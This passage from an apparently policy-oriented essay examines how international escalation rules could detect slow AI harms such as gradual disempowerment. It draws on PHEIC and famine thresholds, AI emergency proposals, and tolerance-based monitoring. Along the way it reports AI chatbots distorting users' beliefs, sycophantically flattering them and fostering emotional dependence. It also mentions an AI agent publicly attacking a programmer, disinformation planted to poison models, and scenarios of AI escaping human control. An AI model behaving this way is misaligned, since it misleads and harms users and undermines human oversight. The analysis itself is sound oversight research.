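Like climate change, the rapid US withdrawal of health aid tests how broadly the definition of a PHEIC can be applied. In March 2026, Matthew Herder and colleagues argued in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that the withdrawal was a PHEIC. The aid freeze of January 2025 closed treatment services for thousands of people with HIV. *US Withdrawal of Global Health Funding is ‘Public Health Emergency’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the UN's AIDS agency estimates there could be six million HIV-related deaths by 2030 if the funding does not resume.

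Herder and colleagues point out that the term "event" covers an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, as well as an actual outbreak. This follows the wording of the regulations, and a sudden funding freeze fits that wording better than climate change does because it has a date and a cause. They accept that the "international spread of disease" is harder to show, since many of the outbreaks they expect have not happened yet, but they answer that the definition concerns risk. They hope a declaration would bring in money and help countries override drug patents.

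This reading would be hard to limit. Wars, trade sanctions and cuts to a country's own health budget can all create a risk of disease that later crosses a border. If they all qualified, the Director-General would often have to decide whether a government's policy was an international emergency, and governments might be less willing to cooperate in the next outbreak.

### Agreed measures or a wider definition

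The famine system depends on a measurable outcome, the death rate, that almost everyone accepts as a harm. Israel disputed whether Gaza had crossed the thresholds, but did not argue that a famine would be acceptable. Gradual disempowerment has no equivalent measure, and some governments may even regard a fully automated ministry as a success. The nearest equivalent would be evidence that people can no longer take back work they have handed to AI, for example because a benefits office cannot process urgent claims without it. Governments would have to agree that this was a harm before anyone could usefully argue about the threshold.

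A declaration on AI disempowerment would also need rules for incomplete data. The IPC can use children's arm measurements when reliable weights and heights are unavailable, because researchers have compared the two methods in many surveys. If one country tested whether its officials caught planted errors and another recorded only how often its officials overrode the AI, reviewers would have no comparable way to convert one result into the other.

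The WHO could avoid most of this preparation by stretching the definition of a PHEIC to cover climate change. It wouldn't have to agree on any new measure, but governments that disliked the decision could dispute the meaning of "event" or "spread" instead of discussing the harm. The definition also couldn't cover gradual disempowerment, because a loss of influence over the economy or the state is not a disease. A declaration on disempowerment would therefore need a new legal basis, which governments could write for slow harms from the start.

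Numerical thresholds also make it easier to declare an emergency over. When hunger in Gaza eased, analysts could compare the new figures with the same thresholds and report that the famine had ended. The climate campaign has not proposed a temperature or a number of deaths at which the WHO should end the emergency.

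## Escalation rules for AI harms that have no single event

Governments that wanted new rules for slow AI harms could borrow from existing proposals on AI emergencies. But the best-known proposals define an emergency as an event, and gradual disempowerment may happen without one.

### Emergencies that start on a particular day

Jon Truby, who works on AI law at the National University of Singapore, argues in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* (TIME, December 2025) that governments should agree in advance on what counts as an AI emergency. He would define this as an "extraordinary event" that results from the development, use or malfunction of AI, risks severe harm across borders, and is too much for any single country to handle. The definition would also cover events in which officials only suspect that AI is involved, because an AI failure could at first look like an ordinary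 outage or cyberattack.

Truby also proposes common triggers, a severity scale, a global coordinator within the UN, and a 24-hour contact point in every country. Officials could send authenticated messages by radio if people no longer trusted what they saw online. In a second TIME article, Truby calls for a similar plan in case a superintelligent AI escapes human control. The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises that article.

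*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, also focuses on sudden crises. It argues that governments may agree on strong international rules only after a "damaging, high-visibility" moment, such as a financial collapse caused by AI failures. It therefore recommends drafting treaties now, with agreed red lines, so that governments can adopt them quickly after such a crisis. One precedent is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. American officials had a full draft ready years before governments agreed to the amendment.

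According to Wilkinson and colleagues, a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer about equally, experts in the field already have authority, and existing institutions can coordinate a response. Gradual disempowerment would probably fail at least the first two conditions. People disagree about whether it is happening, and a country with large AI companies could gain power while others lose it. Wilkinson and colleagues cite climate change as a warning that even a global crisis may produce commitments far too weak for the problem.

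Truby and colleagues list dependence on a few AI providers among the risks, but the crisis they describe is those providers failing simultaneously. If the providers never fail, the dependence could deepen for 20 years without a crisis. Suppose that over that time 30 countries each let AI take over their benefits offices and gradually lose the staff who could do the work. There is no single event, most of the harm stays within each country, and no government asks for help. Truby's definition would not cover this, even if all 30 countries ended up in the same position.

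*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests an earlier trigger. It recommends that Chinese regulators require AI developers to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. This could prevent a disaster rather than only respond to one. But a model's capabilities do not indicate how much work people have handed over to it, since even a fairly weak model could run a benefits office.

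Ignoring slow losses could also make the emergency plans fail. Truby's suggested measures include switching critical infrastructure to manual control, which requires people who can still operate it. If the last of them retired five years earlier, the government might not find out until the emergency.

### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

Some slow harms are already measurable. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

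Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a given situation to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. The study looked for the potential for each of these.

| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could lead the user to false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
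| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts nobody else's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

They illustrate the differences with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them to rank economic growth above nature. It could also write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

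The researchers measured the potential for disempowerment because a transcript rarely reveals what a person values or does afterwards. They compare this potential to the power a doctor has over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about the illness, but most doctors use that power to help.

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small AI model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. AI models also grouped and summarised the results, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' private conversations.

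Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the severe kinds, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The other two severe kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

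In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. For example, some users sent a message the AI had drafted and then came back to say they regretted it. The true figures are probably higher, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice will not return to say so.

Rates this low are sensitive to mistakes by the model that rates the conversations. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,600 harmless conversations as severe, about half of the severe reality distortion cases would be false positives. The results are therefore better evidence of what kinds of problem occur than of exactly how often they occur.

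They also concern individuals. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and more structural, but suggest the two are linked. Before AI replaces people in a job, people who work with AI will probably outcompete those who don't. If the people who work with AI tend to accept its judgements without thinking, work that matters to everyone could drift away from human values while people are still nominally doing it.

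### A rising trend and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The severe rate of 0.076% comes from a single week of ordinary conversations, so nobody knows whether that rate also rose.

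The researchers considered several explanations for the increase:

- Users discussed risky subjects such as relationships more often. This happened, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so it can't be the whole explanation.
- Anthropic released new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, at about the time of the sharpest rise. However, the increase took several months, and a change of model alone would probably have produced a sudden jump.
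- Users became more willing to tell the AI about personal problems.
- Different people started rating conversations, or people rated them for different reasons.

A change in which conversations users rate could raise the measured rate of disempowerment potential even if nothing had become worse. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 500 of them to complain about simple errors, and 20 of the 1,000 have disempowerment potential. The rate is 2%. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, users rate only 600 conversations, and the same 20 make up 3.3%.

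Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, perhaps because they did not know it was false. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, which they often said they regretted. An alarm that relied on complaints would therefore miss many users who did not know the AI had misled them.

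Some effects of AI do not appear in any single conversation, so a reviewer could read every transcript without finding the point at which they happened. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studied people who sought personal advice from sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Using it could make them expect to need more effort to be understood by those closest to them. Over time, they came to treat the AI as a source of advice comparable to friends and family.

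### Eight criteria and ten incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested whether escalation rules catch the incidents they are meant to. They designed eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order.

1. **AI causation:** Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. **Scope:** Does existing law exclude this kind of incident, as it often does for military uses?
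3. **Immediate escalation:** Did AI help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did someone steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works? Did the developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern:** Does the incident have the same root cause as earlier ones? If so, the assessor considers them together.
5. **Harm:** Does the harm belong to a recognised category, and is it at least level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale?
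6. **Spread:** Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility:** Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. **Near miss:** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, either because it meets an immediate condition or because severe harm is spreading across borders. "Alert" means countries should share information or offer help. "Discard" means no international response is necessary.

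The irreversibility criterion is the most relevant to gradual disempowerment because it separates four kinds of recovery: containing the problem, regaining control, restoring the technology and restoring society. A ministry might be able to complete the first three within a week by switching off its AI, recovering the passwords and reinstalling its old software, but still have no caseworkers.

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents, some of them based on allegations.

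| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Met an immediate condition |
| Users of the AI model Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate | Many cases with a shared cause |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
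| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Many cases with a shared cause |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | A wider risk but no severe harm |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli army reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
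| OpenAI allegedly did not report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI might have detected the danger but did not cause it |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The criteria worked best when an incident had a clear beginning and AI's role was easy to identify, as in the hacking case. The result for psychological harm is less convincing. Gomez and colleagues say that individual cases became severe enough to escalate when considered together. On their own severity scale, however, the harm reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, and the framework has no rule for adding those scores. The Grok images had the same problem. Applied strictly, the criteria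 would probably have produced only an alert for both, so the assessors seem to have relied on their own judgement to escalate them.

Other assessors might also have judged the incidents differently, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge, and ten cases cannot represent every kind of AI harm. The military exclusion is a larger problem for any review of disempowerment, as it is for the UN's scientific panel. The exclusion comes from existing laws that the framework follows, and the framework adds none of its own.

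### Four flaws in existing rules

From this exercise, Gomez and colleagues identified four flaws in how current laws define reportable incidents. They looked mainly at the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models.

Most of the rules apply only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, a company whose model weights have been stolen has to report the theft as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The company can detect the theft but probably can't see what the thieves do with the weights. The WHO's rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring countries to report even a single case.

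The laws also consider incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. An assessor who looked at each image separately could have missed the scale of the problem. By contrast, DORA, the EU's law on technology risks in finance, requires firms to combine failures with the same root cause.

Some reporting thresholds can't be applied quickly, and others are so high that they exclude serious harm. The AI Act requires companies to report certain breaches of fundamental rights, but an engineer has no practical way to tell from a system's records whether one has occurred. SB 53 sets a clear threshold of more than 50 people killed or badly injured, or more than $1 billion in property destroyed. A data breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would not meet it. DORA's thresholds are lower and cover several kinds of impact,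 including the number of customers affected, how long a failure lasts and what it costs.

The remaining flaw, which matters most for gradual disempowerment, is that all these rules assume an event with a beginning and an end. Some harms are standing conditions, meaning continuing harms spread over many people, with no clear start or end and no single incident. Gomez and colleagues give as examples psychological harm from chatbots, cumulative manipulation and the slow decline of reliable information.

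OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. These users live all over the world, so the harm crosses borders every week. Criteria applied to this harm would either trigger an alarm every week, which officials would soon ignore, or never trigger one. Better wording would not solve this, because the facts the criteria cover hardly change from one week to the next.

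The estimate also does not show how many of these people AI has harmed. Any group of several hundred million people includes many with a serious mental illness, and some may have started using a chatbot because they were already unwell. A rise in the rate from 0.07% to 0.14% would be more informative than the original figure, though researchers would still have to find out why the rate rose.

Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to fit into the eight criteria. When a ministry replaces its caseworkers with software that works well, the developer has not lost control of the software and there is no incident to report.

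### Monitoring against a tolerance

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring for standing conditions, which means tracking a harm against an agreed baseline and escalating when it departs from that baseline by more than a set amount. The harm's existence alone does not trigger escalation.

Banks already treat fraud this way. If a bank loses about £10 million a year to fraud and has set its tolerance at 25%, it investigates when losses are on course to exceed £12.5 million, rather than calling an emergency meeting about each stolen card. It looks for what has changed, such as a new kind of scam or a fault in its checks.

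The other main precedent, the Bank of England's rules on operational resilience, requires firms to set an "impact tolerance", the point at which a disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. For example, a bank might decide that its customers can manage without online payments for one day. That limit is based on what customers need, so it would be the same whether the bank had ten outages last year or none. A review of human influence might need both a limit of this kind and a rule like the fraud rule, which detects unusual changes.

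Neither approach works until institutions count the same thing. The Basel II banking rules made monitoring possible by setting common categories for losses, so that one bank's "external fraud" meant the same as another's. For AI, Gomez and colleagues recommend proceeding in this order:

1. Agree on categories of harm.
2. Measure them continuously.
3. Set tolerances, such as a limit on sudden spikes, on increases that continue for a set period, or on the total level of a particular harm.

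AI companies have not completed even the first step. OpenAI counts users who show signs of certain mental health conditions, and Anthropic counts conversations with disempowerment potential. These categories overlap, but nobody can add the counts together or use them to tell which company's product is worse.

### What the monitor would need to see

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives an example of a properly defined category: the number of conversations each year in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI encourages or fails to discourage them. This definition specifies the people, the system, the harm and the period, so two companies could count cases in the same way.

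The available data are poor. The OECD's AI incident monitor draws on news reports, and most conversations with AI never make the news. A search of the monitor found eight matching US incidents in 2024 and 77 in 2025. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance, but journalists were also paying more attention to the subject after several widely reported suicides.

A percentage tolerance can also cause false alarms when cases are few. Suppose a country averages eight serious cases a year and sets its tolerance at 25%. The alarm sounds at ten cases, and chance alone would produce ten or more in about 28% of years. With an average of 800 cases, the alarm would sound at 1,000, which would almost never happen by chance. Gomez and colleagues likewise think there are still too few recorded AI incidents for reliable baselines, and that companies will probably have to pool their data.

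Conversation records would provide far larger numbers. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) presents a way for Microsoft and other companies to monitor these records continuously. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues argue that psychological harm cannot be measured directly from records because it depends on the person and builds up over time, so they look for eight kinds of risky behaviour in the AI's responses. These include claiming to have emotions, trying to make users feel that the AI needs them, and promising to agree with users whatever the evidence.

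Their best system uses a cheap program to select suspicious responses and a language model to check them. In a test against human ratings, an average of 86% of its detections were correct, and it found 76% of the cases. On a large collection of real conversations, the cheap program cut the language model's checks by 97%, so a company could afford to run the system every day. The system needs only the AI's responses, so an outside reviewer without access to the model could also use it.

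A system that misses a quarter of cases can still reveal a trend, as long as it misses the same proportion every year. That proportion may change when companies replace their models. Suppose the true number of cases stays at 1,000, but a new model uses less obvious phrasing and the system's detection rate falls from 76% to 57%. The recorded number drops from 760 to 570, an apparent improvement of 25%. Human raters would have to check a fresh sample after each major release. Akpinar and colleagues validated their system with a single human rater, but a rule with legal consequences would require more than one.

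A baseline set from each company's own past record would be too lenient on the companies with the worst records. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested how often AI models abandon a firm view on an everyday question to agree with the user. The rates ranged from 5% to 56%, and more capable models generally did better. If every company were allowed to exceed its own rate by 25%, the best model would trigger escalation at 6.25%, while the worst wouldn't until it reached 70%. A common limit would be fairer to users, though some companies would exceed it on the first day.

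Companies hold most of the necessary data but have the least incentive to report a problem, so Gomez and colleagues see a case for mandatory reporting. But company data would not be enough to detect every harm. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a plain-language summary of the research, Gomez and Machado point out that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

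The gap would be even wider for gradual disempowerment. A developer can see that a ministry sends it 50,000 claims a day, but it can't see that the ministry has closed its training programme, so the ministry would have to report the closure itself.

### A harm that doubles without an alarm

Even with perfect data, a rule that allows some increase each year can miss a steady rise. Suppose a regulator acts only if the number of harmful cases rises by more than 25% in a year. If the number starts at 100 and grows by 20% a year, the regulator never acts.

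| Year | Harm | Alarm level, 25% above the previous year | Alarm level, 25% above year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 125 |
| 1 | 120 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 144 | 150 | 125 |
| 3 | 173 | 180 | 125 |
| 4 | 207 | 216 | 125 |

The alarm never sounds with the moving baseline, because each year's increase becomes part of what the regulator treats as normal. Meanwhile, the harm doubles in four years and is six times its original level after ten. The alarm sounds in year 2 if the baseline is fixed at year 0.

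Gradual disempowerment consists of many small changes, so it is especially dangerous if the people monitoring it get used to each one. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so failed to notice how much had already been lost. An official who has never worked without AI might likewise see nothing unusual in an office that cannot function without it.

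Comparing over a longer period helps, but sufficiently slow growth still won't trigger action. If the regulator acts when the harm has risen by more than 50% in three years, growth of 20% a year triggers action because it adds up to 73%. Growth of 14% a year adds up to only 48% and never does, yet the harm doubles in a little over five years. Gomez and colleagues also suggest acting when a harm crosses a set level, which would eventually catch any continuing increase if that level stays fixed.

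The regulator also has to choose whether to set its tolerance as a rate or a number. If the share of conversations with severe reality distortion potential stays at 0.076% while daily use doubles from 100 million conversations to 200 million, the number rises from 76,000 a day to 152,000. A regulator tracking only the rate would miss this increase. An average can also hide a shift between groups, such as a rise among teenagers offset by a fall among adults. Gomez and colleagues think severity scores should account for how vulnerable the affected people are, which would make such a shift easier to notice.

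With a fixed baseline, the harm in the table stays above 125 once it passes that level, so the regulator again has an alarm that never stops. One solution is to set several levels in advance with a different action at each. The regulator could order an investigation at 125, require companies to change their products at 150, and ask for an international review at 200. It could still raise the baseline if circumstances changed, but only through a public decision with published reasons.

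Someone also has to choose the starting year. For most chatbot harms, a baseline from before people used chatbots would be zero, so an alarm level 25% higher would also be zero, and a single case would set off the alarm. Any later year is partly arbitrary. If the regulator in the example had started monitoring in year 3, when the harm was already 173, its fixed alarm level would be 216, and the alarm would sound in year 5 instead of year 2.

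The choice of baseline date could determine whether escalation begins. In Anthropic's feedback data, disempowerment potential rose during 2025. With a baseline from the end of that year, the increase would count as normal, while a baseline from the end of 2024 might trigger escalation immediately. An AI company has a reason to prefer the later date. Gomez and colleagues warn that, without common definitions and continuous monitoring, developers will in effect set their own baselines.

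For some kinds of lost influence, governments could set a limit based on need, as the Bank of England does, instead of choosing a baseline year. For example, a benefits office that must be able to process 250 urgent claims a day without AI needs that capacity whether it could once process 600 or 6,000.
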